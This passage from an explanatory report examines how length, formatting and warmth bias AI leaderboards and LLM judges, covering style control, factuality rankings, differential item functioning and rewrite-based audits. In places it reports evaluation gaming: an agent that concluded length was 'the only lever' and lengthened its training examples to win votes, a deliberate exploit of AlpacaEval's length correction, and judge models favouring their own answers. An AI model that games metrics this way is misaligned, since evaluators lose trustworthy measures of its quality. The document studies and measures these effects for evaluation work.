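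Adjusting the French ranking for formatting lowered its correlation with all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it with six. The broadest benchmark, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines results from many tests and shared 38 models with the French ranking. Its correlation with the raw ranking was 0.717, which fell to 0.703 after the formatting adjustment and 0.635 after the full adjustment.

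None of these differences is statistically reliable, and some benchmarks shared as few as ten models with the ranking. The comparison with the Epoch index didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it can't be used to assess the two largest moves. The benchmarks also test subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, so they could miss an improvement in how well the ranking reflects honesty, though nobody has shown that the correction produces one. For now, the French results give no reason to think that the adjusted ranking is more accurate, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

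### What the correction can get wrong

Regression can separate length from quality only if it has some measure of quality. Suppose voters reward length itself with strength $a$ and completeness with strength $b$, and each extra unit of length brings $c$ units of completeness on average. Nobody has measured completeness, so the coefficient for length absorbs its effect:

$$\gamma \approx a + bc$$

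Style control then subtracts $\gamma$ times the difference in length. If $a$ is 0.05 and $bc$ is 0.20, the coefficient is 0.25, close to Arena's, and four fifths of the correction removes credit for more complete answers. If a model instead rambles mainly when it doesn't know the answer, $c$ is negative, so the coefficient is too small and the correction leaves some of the bias in place.

To show how far the length correction could be gamed, Dubois and colleagues cut a model's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The model's losses then coincided perfectly with short answers, so the regression attributed them to length and predicted that the model would do very well at equal length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, and the corrected one was 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of $\phi$, which makes the regression attribute losses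 to the model before attributing them to length, reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score. The penalty barely affected entries that weren't gamed.

In the first round of RSI Arena, the model trained by the DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent gave answers with a median length of 61 tokens and came last. In the second round, the median was 508 tokens, and the model's raw rating rose from 386 points below NVIDIA Instruct to 81 below. With style control, it rose from 207 below to 35 below, so the correction removed a little under half of the 305-point improvement and left 172 points.

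Those 172 points could be a real gain. In the first round, more than a fifth of the model's answers were shorter than 150 characters, and people who wanted an explanation had reason to be dissatisfied. But the model's results on capability benchmarks hardly changed. Across the ten agent-made models in the first round, median length also correlated almost as strongly with the adjusted ratings (0.72) as with the raw ones (0.78). The votes don't show whether the longer answers were mostly better or the correction was too weak.

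One agent concluded from its feedback that length was "the only lever" on votes, and rewrote its instructions and training examples to produce longer answers. Huang and colleagues found that agents also used the votes to fix real faults, such as repetition and needless refusals.

The leaderboard corrects for differences between models' usual lengths, but it estimates the coefficients mostly from variation within each model's responses. Suppose model A usually writes 600 tokens and model B usually writes 300. The regression gives each model its own strength, and these strengths absorb any steady advantage A has over B, including whatever A gains from its usual length. The estimate of $\gamma$ therefore depends mostly on comparisons such as whether A does better when it writes 700 tokens than when it writes 500. The leaderboard then applies that estimate to the 300-token gap between the two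 models' usual lengths.

This correction works if readers respond to a model's habit in the same way as to an occasional departure from it, which they may not. A model tends to write 700 tokens when the question is big and the extra length is useful, but a model that writes 600 tokens about everything may be tiresome. In the French data, the coefficient for bold type was +29.1% when the analysis ignored which models were competing and +11.0% when it allowed for this. Better models might use more bold type, which would make the lower figure fairer. But if readers reward the habit itself, the lower figure corrects too little.

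AlpacaEval takes this further by estimating $\phi$ separately for each model, from that model's answers alone. Falcon 7B Instruct had an average answer length of 478, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. Predicting its score at equal length means extending a line well beyond most of the answers used to draw it. (A benchmark that supplies comparison answers of matching length doesn't need the extrapolation.)

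Assuming that length has a linear effect is itself risky. In the French votes, extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% among shorter answers but only 6.3% among longer ones. AlpacaEval's tanh and Arena's proportional differences both allow for diminishing returns in some way, but neither was designed around data like these.

Finally, the correction adjusts only for features that someone has measured. Warmth, flattery and humour can still affect an adjusted rating, and the coefficients for tone that Chen and colleagues estimated on Arena show that some of this matters to voters. Adding more features doesn't fully solve the problem, because each one may partly reflect real quality, which the correction would then remove. Varied vocabulary had the largest positive coefficient in the full French analysis, and it isn't obvious that a ranking should ignore it.

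The correction is still useful. A large gap between a model's raw and adjusted ranks suggests that its position depends heavily on the length and formatting of its answers, or on something correlated with them. A rank that holds under several versions of the correction is more reliable. But the adjusted score is much less trustworthy as an estimate of content quality, which is usually what people want from a behavioural benchmark.

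### Checking facts instead of discounting style

In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that adds a direct measure of factual error, which style might hide, rather than removing the effect of style. Users can select it from the leaderboard's menu of corrections, but it is not the default, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

The procedure starts with a random sample of contests. Software breaks each answer into single claims and keeps those that someone could check on the web. "The current president of the US is 82 years old" qualifies, while a claim that the president is doing a good job does not. AI agents with access to search then estimate the probability that each claim is true. If $\bar p_A$ and $\bar p_B$ are the averages for the two answers, the factual result of the contest is

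$$y_{\text{fact}} = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar p_A - \bar p_B}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is a constant that makes these results vary about as much as human votes do. A wide gap in accuracy counts almost as a full win and a narrow one as nearly a draw. If only one answer makes checkable claims, the contest is a draw when those claims are true on the whole and a loss for that answer when they are false.

Arena then looks for the ratings that best fit both kinds of result, by minimising a weighted sum of two prediction errors:

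$$L = (1 - w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}}$$

The default weight $w$ is 25%. At 0% the ranking depends on votes alone, and at 100% on accuracy alone. By the launch, Arena had checked more than two million claims, and 87% of those from ordinary chat were true.

With more weight on accuracy, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rose or kept their places, while Claude and Gemini models fell or kept theirs. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 fell sharply. Across all models, accuracy and popularity had only a weak positive correlation, so a high place in the vote is poor evidence that a model gets its facts right.

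Arena presents this partly as an answer to people who want style removed. "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do," it argues in its announcement, because a chat model has to communicate and good formatting helps. On this view, the problem is that polish can distract voters from an answer's mistakes, and the remedy is to look for those mistakes. The argument is quite persuasive. Style control lowers a model's score for using headings whether or not the content contains errors, while the factual check doesn't penalise an accurate, well-presented answer. The check also avoids deciding how much of the effect of length is deserved.

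Combining human votes with a factual accuracy score reduces the effect of register but doesn't cancel it. Suppose two models are equally accurate and one wins 56% of the votes because it writes more. With a 25% weight on accuracy, its fitted win rate is 0.75 × 56 + 0.25 × 50, or 54.5%, so it keeps three quarters of its lead. Only the human votes discourage evasion, since an answer that makes no checkable claims cannot lose the factual contest. Because the accuracy score averages over claims, an answer with one true claim also scores as well as an answer with ten.

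The larger limitation is that many behaviours people want to benchmark involve no facts to look up. For example, a search agent would find no claim to check in a reply that calls a weak business plan brilliant. In Arena's ranking, only the voters would judge that flattery, and they may have liked it.

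## Finding the test items that register decides

Style control adjusts a whole ranking without changing the individual items. Benchmark designers usually want to know which items reward warmth or plainness so they can rewrite or rescore them. Existing results can show this only if they include every model's score on every item, which is one reason to support the proposal in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026).

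### Measuring the register of an answer

Analysts first score each answer's register. A short script can reproducibly count words, headings, bold phrases, emoji and uses of "I". A language model can label warmth and sarcasm, as in the tone study of Arena's votes and the Feedback Forensics toolkit.

*HumT DumT* takes another route and derives a score from the probabilities that a language model gives to a text. The score, HumT, measures whether the text sounds more like the words of a person or of a thing:

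$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

Here $s$ is the first 300 characters of the answer, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, supplies the probabilities. "Hello!" scores above zero and a piece of code scores below it. Related measures use other words, such as "friend" and "mentor" on the top line and "stranger" and "enemy" on the bottom for warmth. Four students who knew the project labelled sample texts, and the texts that most of them called human-like had clearly higher HumT scores.

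Overall, people slightly preferred less human-like answers. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers was 4% in PRISM and 1–2% in four other human preference datasets. The preference was reversed for replies to greetings, but this could be due to chance. HumT rose with social closeness (a correlation of 0.87) and warmth (0.45), and fell as the language sounded higher in status (−0.80).

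Voters may have been rejecting thin answers rather than a human-like tone, because texts with high scores also tended to be shorter and less analytical. In a more direct test, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to sound less human-like and showed people its new answers beside the original model's. People preferred the new answers 40% of the time and the originals 36%, a difference that could be due to chance.

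HumT scores also depend on subject matter. "I'd like to eat healthy" scores as human-like and a line of code does not, whatever tone the writer intended. It is therefore safest to compare scores between answers to the same prompt.

The item-level methods below also need a score for each model's default register, which is best measured on neutral prompts from outside the benchmark. Refusals tend to be short and formal, so a model that passes a refusal test may look terse because it refused. A register score taken from those answers would partly reflect the model's test result.

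### Predicting the score from register alone

A quick check is to see how well register alone predicts passes and failures. The analyst fits a simple statistical model using only register features, such as length, emoji count and HumT, and tests it on results that were not used to fit it. If 60% of answers pass, the model has to be right more than 60% of the time, because always guessing "pass" would be right that often.

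RewardBench, which tests whether a model prefers a right answer to a wrong one, contains an extreme case. In Math-PRM, one of its sets of mathematical solutions, *HumT DumT* found the word "I" in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the right ones. A rule that picks the answer without "I", and guesses when neither contains it, would score about 97% without doing any mathematics.

Elsewhere RewardBench favours the opposite register. In its chat section, the right answer may be the one that opens with "Sure, I can help with that!" When the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to sound less human-like, its score on Math-PRM rose from 54% to 81%, but its score on an easy set of chat questions fell from 91% to 12%. Guessing would have given 50%. The overall score rose only from 65% to 70%, which hides both changes. Tone was probably not the whole cause, since training on 500 ordinary preference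 pairs not selected for tone raised the Math-PRM score to 91% and lowered the easy chat score to 22%.

The analyst should test the predictor on models that were not in its training data. Sun and colleagues showed with their classifier that register can identify which model wrote a text. A predictor that identifies a strong model this way will predict passes even if register didn't affect the results. Accurate predictions for unfamiliar models still don't prove bias, because longer answers may be more complete. If the predictions are poor, they rule out bias only from the features that the analyst included.

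### Comparing models at the same level

A register-only predictor can show that a benchmark has a problem without showing which items cause it. Educational testers look for individual unfair questions with a method called *differential item functioning*, or DIF. *A DIF Primer* (2003), from the American testing organisation ETS, defines it by comparing people from different groups who have approximately equal knowledge and skill. If they do not do equally well on an item, the item is suspect. For instance, a mathematics question in difficult English may be harder for second-language speakers than for others who are just as good at mathematics.

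On a benchmark, the test-takers are models and the groups can be warm and plain ones. The logistic form of the method gives the chance that model $i$ passes item $j$:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{pass}) = \underbrace{\theta_i}_{\text{model level}} - \underbrace{b_j}_{\text{item difficulty}} + \underbrace{\gamma_j}_{\text{item effect}} \times \underbrace{R_i}_{\text{register}}$$

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 50% chance has a logit of zero. The model level $\theta_i$ is how well the model does across the benchmark, and the difficulty $b_j$ lowers every model's chance of passing that item. Register $R_i$ can be 1 for a warm model and 0 for a plain one, or a continuous score. The item effect $\gamma_j$ is how much a warm register raises the chance of passing the item. When it is zero, warm and plain models at the same level have the same chance. Without the last term,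 the equation is the simplest model in *item response theory*, which estimates the levels of test-takers and the properties of items together.

Suppose 20 warm and 20 plain models have the same total score. On one item, 14 of the warm models pass (70%) and 9 of the plain ones (45%). The odds of passing are 14 to 6 (2.33) for the warm models and 9 to 11 (0.82) for the plain ones, so the *odds ratio* is 2.33 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.85. The item effect is the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, 1.05. A plain model with this total score has a logit of −0.20 on the item, which is a 45% chance of passing. Adding 1.05 gives the logit for a warm model, 0.85, which is a 70% chance.

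Real models rarely have identical totals. The *Mantel–Haenszel* version of the method therefore sorts them into bands by their score on all the other items, compares warm and plain models within each band, and combines the results. The example above becomes the middle band of a larger one:

| Score on the other items | Warm models passing | Plain models passing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 of 30 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 2.67 |
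| Middle | 14 of 20 (70%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 2.85 |
| High | 9 of 10 (90%) | 23 of 30 (77%) | 2.74 |
| All models | 35 of 60 (58%) | 34 of 60 (57%) | 1.07 |

Across all models, the item looks fair. But half of the warm models are in the low band, compared with only a sixth of the plain ones. The warm models pass as often overall because the item favours them in every band. The combined odds ratio is

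$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k A_k D_k / N_k}{\sum_k B_k C_k / N_k}$$

where, in band $k$, $A_k$ warm models pass and $B_k$ fail, $C_k$ plain models pass and $D_k$ fail, and $N_k$ is the number of models. Here $\alpha$ is 2.77.

In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues give the usual thresholds, which come from ETS. An odds ratio below 1.5 is a negligible effect, 1.5 to 2 is moderate, and 2 or more is large. A ratio of 0.5 or less is also a large effect, but in favour of plain models. Zeinfeld and colleagues flag an item only if the effect is at least moderate and statistically significant. The open-source library torch_measure runs the Mantel–Haenszel test on a table of models and items.

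The logistic version doesn't need bands and can use a continuous register score. Zeinfeld and colleagues also add a term for the product of level and group, which detects items where the difference grows, shrinks or reverses between weak and strong test-takers.

### Bias that every item shares

Neither version can detect a bias that affects all items equally. Suppose warmth adds 1 to the logit on every item. Warm models then get higher totals, which are counted as a higher level. Within each band, warm and plain models pass at the same rates, so no item looks suspect. If warmth instead adds 1.5 on half of the items and 0.5 on the rest, the estimated effects are roughly +0.5 and −0.5, so half of the items appear to favour plain models even though all favour warm ones.

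One remedy is to match models only on *anchors*, items that the analyst has reason to think are fair. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for questions that became easier or harder in translation. They used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least between languages as anchors. Anchors chosen this way would still contain any bias that affects every item in the test. For a sycophancy benchmark with a language-model judge, better anchors would be items that a program can score, such as those testing whether the model abandons a correct multiple-choice answer when the user objects.

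Another option is to use the register of each answer instead of the model's average. This reveals a shared effect, but the estimate depends on how a model's results change when its answers depart from its usual register. Style control has the same weakness.

Comparing several benchmarks can also reveal a bias that one benchmark hides. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested 192 models on eight benchmarks of refusal and truthfulness. Among the 134 models with complete scores, three underlying factors explained 77% of the variation in the models' levels. The researchers named the factors after the behaviour that the benchmarks seemed to share, but the groups also coincide with methods of scoring:

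| Factor | Benchmarks | How they score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Smaller trained scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Matching set phrases |

AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both test whether a model refuses harmful requests, yet neither falls in the refusal group, possibly because of how they are scored. A program that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't" will miss refusals worded differently, so it partly measures phrasing. Eight benchmarks are too few to tell how much of the grouping comes from scoring and how much from behaviour.

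HarmBench rewards refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. Models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other, so two models matched on their total score over all eight benchmarks could still behave very differently. If they differed on an item, the difference might have nothing to do with register.

### Few models and many items

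School examinations can have thousands of test-takers, while a benchmark may have results for a few dozen models. In the invented example, the middle band alone gives an odds ratio of 2.85, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 10.5, which includes 1 (no effect). All 120 models together give an interval from about 1.1 to 7.

Estimates of how well a test item separates strong models from weak ones can be unstable even with data from 192 models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, found the 25 items that separated models best in the first half, and checked those items in the second. On AdvBench, the items kept only 28% of their apparent power to separate models. Adding assumptions that discourage extreme estimates raised this to 68%. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also caution, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, that AI benchmark data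 often departs from the conditions of human testing.

Running the same models repeatedly is a poor substitute for testing more models. Zeinfeld and colleagues compared chatbots with students on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam, and obtained 120 sets of answers by running six chatbots 20 times each. In a study of register, the 20 runs of each chatbot would share a default register, so the sample would be much closer to six test-takers than to 120.

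Large benchmarks also produce false alarms. With 1,000 items and the usual 5% significance level, about 50 items will look significant by chance even if register has no effect. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a report from the testing organisation ACT, likewise notes that when testers flag only about 5% of the items on a school test, many of the flags may be mistakes. Dhar and colleagues used a standard correction intended to keep false alarms to 5% of the flagged items. Any such correction also misses more of the real effects, especially with few models.

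A placebo test shows how many false alarms to expect. Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of students and repeated the analysis 50 times. Both groups were then students, so any flagged item was a false alarm. The Mantel–Haenszel method flagged many items at least once, while the logistic method flagged none on the entrance exam. An analyst can run the same test for register by shuffling the "warm" and "plain" labels among the models.

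The direction of each effect is also worth checking. In that study's published tables, the two methods give opposite results for which group had the advantage on all 20 items that both flagged, probably because someone reversed a sign. For example, the chatbots answered one chemistry question correctly 92% of the time and the students 43%, yet the Mantel–Haenszel results list it as a chatbot disadvantage.

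### What flagged items do to a ranking

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, used far more models, between 1,823 and 5,000 for each of five benchmarks. They grouped the models into five families, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They used the models from half of the uploaders to find items that favoured some families over others at equal ability. They then dropped the half of the items with the largest family differences, keeping the mix of topics and difficulty the same, and ranked the other uploaders' models on the remaining items.

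The overall rankings barely changed, with only 2.5–4.2% of pairs of models from different families swapping places. Among those pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, however, 30.9–47.1% swapped on four of the benchmarks, compared with 11.4–25.2% when the same number of items was dropped at random. On the fifth benchmark, WinoGrande, dropping the selected items made no more difference than dropping random ones.

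A lead of less than one point can therefore depend on which items a benchmark happens to contain. No family gained consistently across the five benchmarks, so the result does not suggest that one family is favoured. The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning with fixed answers, and families differ in much more than register. An analysis of register could follow the same steps, grouping models as warm or plain instead of by family, but it would need many models of each kind.

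### Reading the flagged items

A large odds ratio doesn't show why two groups perform differently on an item. Briggs, in *Differential Item Functioning*, describes DIF as necessary but not sufficient for an item to be biased. For example, warm models might fail two hypothetical items on a sycophancy test more often than plain models at the same level. In the first, a user shares a poem, and the judge fails any answer that sounds effusive, even if it lists the poem's faults. In the second, a user insists that it's safe to stop taking antibiotics early, and the warm models agree.

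The two items could have identical statistics, but only the poem item has a scoring problem. The antibiotics item shows a real difference in behaviour, which is plausible because Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm made them more sycophantic. Deleting every flagged item would remove some of the benchmark's best questions, so somebody has to read the items with the largest effects, together with the answers and the judge's verdicts.

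Reading the flagged questions can also mislead, because people can find an explanation for almost any list. Zeinfeld and colleagues gave two chemistry experts the flagged questions and told them which group each one favoured. The experts concluded that chatbots did well on rule-based problems and badly on diagrams and subtle wording. The experts may be right, but they did not examine the unflagged questions, which might have had the same features.

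In a stricter procedure, Zheng and Yang paired 250 flagged items with unflagged ones of similar topic and difficulty, then had two language models label the content of each item without indicating which items were flagged. None of the ten main features, such as whether an item involved space or time, reliably distinguished the flagged items from the unflagged ones. Subtler features may still distinguish them, since the labels were broad and the researchers did not check them against human experts.

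Some flagged items may also reflect content that belongs in the test. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, analysed 42,180 questions from American school assessments and found that many words associated with DIF came from minor topics the test designers had included on purpose. They suggest this is why expert reviews of flagged questions are often inconclusive.

To check for register effects, a reader should get a mix of flagged and unflagged items without labels. For each item, the reader can note whether the prompt invites a particular tone, whether the scoring rule mentions tone, and whether the warm and plain answers say the same thing. If the flagged items differ from the others on these points, register is a credible explanation. Rewriting the failed answers in a different register and rescoring them can then test that explanation directly.

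## Rewriting answers to measure the effect of register

If a warm answer fails an item and a plain rewrite passes, the model probably lost the point because of the warmth, provided that the two versions differ only in register.

Researchers can change the register at different stages of a test, with different side effects:

| Intervention | What stays the same | What it may disturb |
|---|---|---|
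| Tell the tested model to use another register | The model, the questions and the judge | What the model decides to say or do |
| Have a second model rewrite the tested model's answers | The tested model's decisions, the rival's answers and the judge | Claims, caveats and quality of writing, on one side only |
| Rewrite all answers into one register before judging | The judge, and the treatment each side receives | Content on both sides, and any register that is part of the target behaviour |

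The easiest way to change a model's register is to instruct it, as the concise and detailed prompts in AlpacaEval did. But style instructions can also change behaviour, so the new score reflects changes in what the model does as well as the judge's reaction to its tone.

Rewriting a finished answer avoids that problem because the tested model has already produced the content. If the rewrite preserves that content, any change in the score comes from the judge's reaction to the new register.

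*Normalisation* means rewriting all the answers in one register. It is more a correction than a measurement, but comparing the scores before and after it shows how much register mattered.

### Rewriting twice

Language models tend to tidy up whatever they rewrite. If a plain rewrite also has fewer typos than the warm original, a judge may prefer it for the spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, propose a remedy, which is to rewrite every answer twice and leave the original out of the comparison. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method to make their pairs of answers. Applied to warmth, it works as follows:

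1. Label each answer as warm or plain.
2. Have a language model rewrite each answer in the opposite register, with an instruction to change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result back into the original register.
4. Score both rewrites with the judge or reward model under study.
5. Subtract the plain rewrite's score from the warm rewrite's score, and average the differences over all the answers.

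In symbols, let $w_i = 1$ if answer $y_i$ began warm and $0$ if it began plain. $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is a rewrite of $y$ into register $w$, and $R$ is the score. The difference for one answer is

$$\delta_i = \begin{cases} R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 0), 1)) - R(\text{Re}(y_i, 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 1 \\ R(\text{Re}(y_i, 1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y_i, 1), 0)) & \text{if } w_i = 0 \end{cases}$$

and the estimated effect of warmth is the average of the $\delta_i$. Both texts in each comparison come from the rewriter, so its tidying should benefit them equally.

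Reber and colleagues tested this by measuring the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. A reward model gave one of these, with typos in 30% of its words, a score of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, correcting the typos unasked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would wrongly attribute the 2.0-point difference to the initial vowel, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

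The same thing happened across the whole collection. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative. So did the *naive* estimate, which is the average score of answers with the attribute minus the average score of those without it. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

On several leading reward models, naive estimates of the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much larger than RATE's, while those for positive sentiment were smaller. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' apparent bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons, in which longer answers also differ in other ways. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that some preference for length remained after the double rewrite in other models, which chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs.

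### When the errors do not cancel

RATE's key assumption is that the rewriter makes the same kinds of unintended change, equally often, when adding warmth and when removing it. The proof also assumes that these changes affect the score by the same amount in either register. This would fail if, for example, a judge penalised typos more in a formal answer than in a chatty one.

Correcting typos fits the key assumption well, but changing tone may not. A rewriter that makes an answer warmer may also add reassurance and offers of help, and one that makes it plainer may delete a useful caveat along with the pleasantries. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so RATE includes them in its estimate of the effect of warmth.

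Some of the sample rewrites that Reber and colleagues published clearly fail in this way. In one, GPT-4o was asked only to make the sentiment negative, but it changed a list of what a criminal justice degree can do into a list of what it is "unable" to do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. RATE would attribute the whole difference of 0.070 between the two rewrites to sentiment, although the negative version also made a different claim.

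*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that adding a feature and removing it don't have equal and opposite effects. The researchers trained language models, called explainers, to name features that seemed to raise a reward model's scores. They then tested each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring of two answers and removing it from the higher-scoring one. In eight of nine combinations of explainer and reward model, adding the feature raised the score more often than removing it lowered the score. Only 38–48% of the features passed both tests. The explainers may have named some features wrongly, so the results don't necessarily show a problem with the rewriter, but they are a good reason to report the two directions separately. If a warm model does suspiciously well on a benchmark, the effect of removing warmth from warm answers is the more relevant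 figure.

### Putting every answer into one register

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used normalisation to study *self-preference*, a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers. A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so the researchers compared the win rate it gave itself with the one that a panel of other models gave it. They then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both competitors' answers in an "attractive" or a humorous style and repeated the comparison. The figures below are the judge's excess win rate, in percentage points:

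| Judge | Style of the rewrites | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Self-preference fell in every row but did not disappear. The changes for the two large models are tiny, since 0.8 points is a net change of four verdicts out of 500. The fall for Llama 3.1 8B is much larger. The remaining self-preference may come from content, if a judge prefers answers that make the points it would have made. However, the check on whether the rewrites kept their meaning was weak, because it used a plot of numerical representations of the texts, which would show a change of topic but could easily miss a dropped "not".

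Normalising style can also strengthen a judge's preference for its own answers. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, gave judges pairs of answers about long reading passages in which only one answer was correct. When the judge's own answer was wrong, replacing two of its words with synonyms made the judge more likely to choose the rival's correct answer. Mistral Small's accuracy in these cases, for instance, rose from 26.8% to 33.5%. But when the researchers tried to remove the style difference entirely by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, self-preference increased. They think that without a difference in style, the judge chose whichever answer it agreed with.

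In one of the two studies, a third party, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote both answers, whereas in Mahbub and Feng's the judge rewrote only its opponent's. An audit should use a third party to rewrite both answers, because a judge could weaken an answer it disagrees with when paraphrasing it.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) uses a stricter version of normalisation. It instructs a model to rewrite two candidate answers in the style of a third response so that they differ only in the essence of the answer. This suits questions with a short answer, such as whether a statement is true. In most behavioural items, it would erase differences in caveats and explanations that the judge has to assess.

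Normalisation can also show that register is not the problem. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to mark 224 mathematics answers by high-school students. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by at least two marks on 28.7% of them, but on only 12.8% of a matching set of answers written by language models. Students write less tidily than models, so the researchers tested whether style explained the gap. They rewrote 72 answers that the judge had marked inaccurately, putting them in a standard format but keeping the reasoning.

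After the rewrite, 64 of the 72 (88.9%) were still at least two marks out, and only two received the right mark. Style may explain little of the improvement in the other eight, because all 72 had been chosen for being marked wrongly, and marking them again without rewriting would probably have corrected a few by chance. Style was therefore not the main cause of these failures. Mao and colleagues think the judges failed because the reasoning in the answers was more varied and less predictable than that of language models.

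### An invented audit of 200 items

In an example of the second intervention, a model that writes in a warm register and a rival that writes in a plain one both answer 200 benchmark items, and a judge picks the better answer to each. The warm model wins 116, or 58%. Another model then rewrites the warm model's answers in the rival's plain register, and the same judge compares them with the rival's original answers. The win rate falls to 51%.

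| | Wins after rewriting | Loses after rewriting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won before rewriting | 86 | 30 | 116 |
| Lost before rewriting | 16 | 68 | 84 |
| Total | 102 | 98 | 200 |

The 154 items with the same result both times contain no evidence about the direction of the change. Of the other 46, the model lost 30 and gained 16. If rewriting made no difference on average, each of these items would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. *McNemar's test* measures how far the split is from even:

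$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30 - 16)^2}{30 + 16} = \frac{196}{46} \approx 4.3$$

A value at least this large would occur about 4% of the time by chance (p ≈ 0.04). An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated 58% and 51% as results from two separate sets of items would get p ≈ 0.16 and might miss the effect.

The result is still borderline. The formula is an approximation, and the exact coin-toss calculation gives p ≈ 0.054. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about 0.4 to 13.6 percentage points, so register might explain anywhere from almost none of the model's lead to more than all of it. As for the 16 gains, plain answers may score better on some items, or the judge may be inconsistent. The analyst can check the judge's consistency by having it judge the original answers a second time.

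### Checking the rewrites

Before blaming the judge for the 30 losses, someone has to confirm that the rewritten answers mean the same as the originals. Asking a language model to do this is tempting but risky. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted one change of meaning in each of 80 passages, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly". Four models then had to say whether the new passage preserved the original meaning. In one condition the rest of the passage was untouched. In another, Gemma 4 had reworded everything except the altered sentence. A third used the same reworded passages but gave the models a checklist of things to compare, including certainty, frequency and negation. The table shows how often each model wrongly approved the passage:

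| Model checking the meaning | Rest untouched | Rest reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Every model missed many more of the changes when the surrounding prose also differed, as it does in a register audit. DeepSeek identified one change from "often" to "always" but classed it as minor. The checklist helped a great deal, but Kaliutau did not test it on faithful paraphrases, so it may reject too many of them. Although Gemma, the rewriter, was instructed to keep every fact and qualification, a review of 24 of its passages found a possible further change of meaning in 20.

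People should therefore compare each original with its rewrite, without knowing which one the judge preferred. They should look for changes in claims, caveats, advice and whether the answer refuses the request. In the invented audit, suppose the rewriter dropped a useful warning from ten of the 30 lost items and changed nothing important elsewhere. Without those ten, the split is 20 to 16, which is too close to even to show a register effect.

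The next check is a *placebo rewrite*, in which the same rewriter rewords each answer but keeps its register. Any change in the win rate then comes from the rewriting itself. Suppose the placebo answers win 56% of the items. Rewriting alone then accounts for two points of the seven-point drop, and the change of register for the other five. To test whether those five points are a real effect, the placebo should be compared with the plain rewrite item by item. If the model loses 26 items and gains 16 between those two versions, McNemar's test gives a statistic of 2.4 and p ≈ 0.12, and the apparent effect of register is no longer convincing. RATE's second rewrite, which returns an answer to its original register, has a similar purpose.

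A placebo is necessary because even light editing by a language model can alter a text substantially. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026), three models revised 86 student essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks do not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America is not ready. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed the "perhaps". The models also received an expert's comments on each essay, which may have prompted some of the changes but would hardly explain the reversed comparison.

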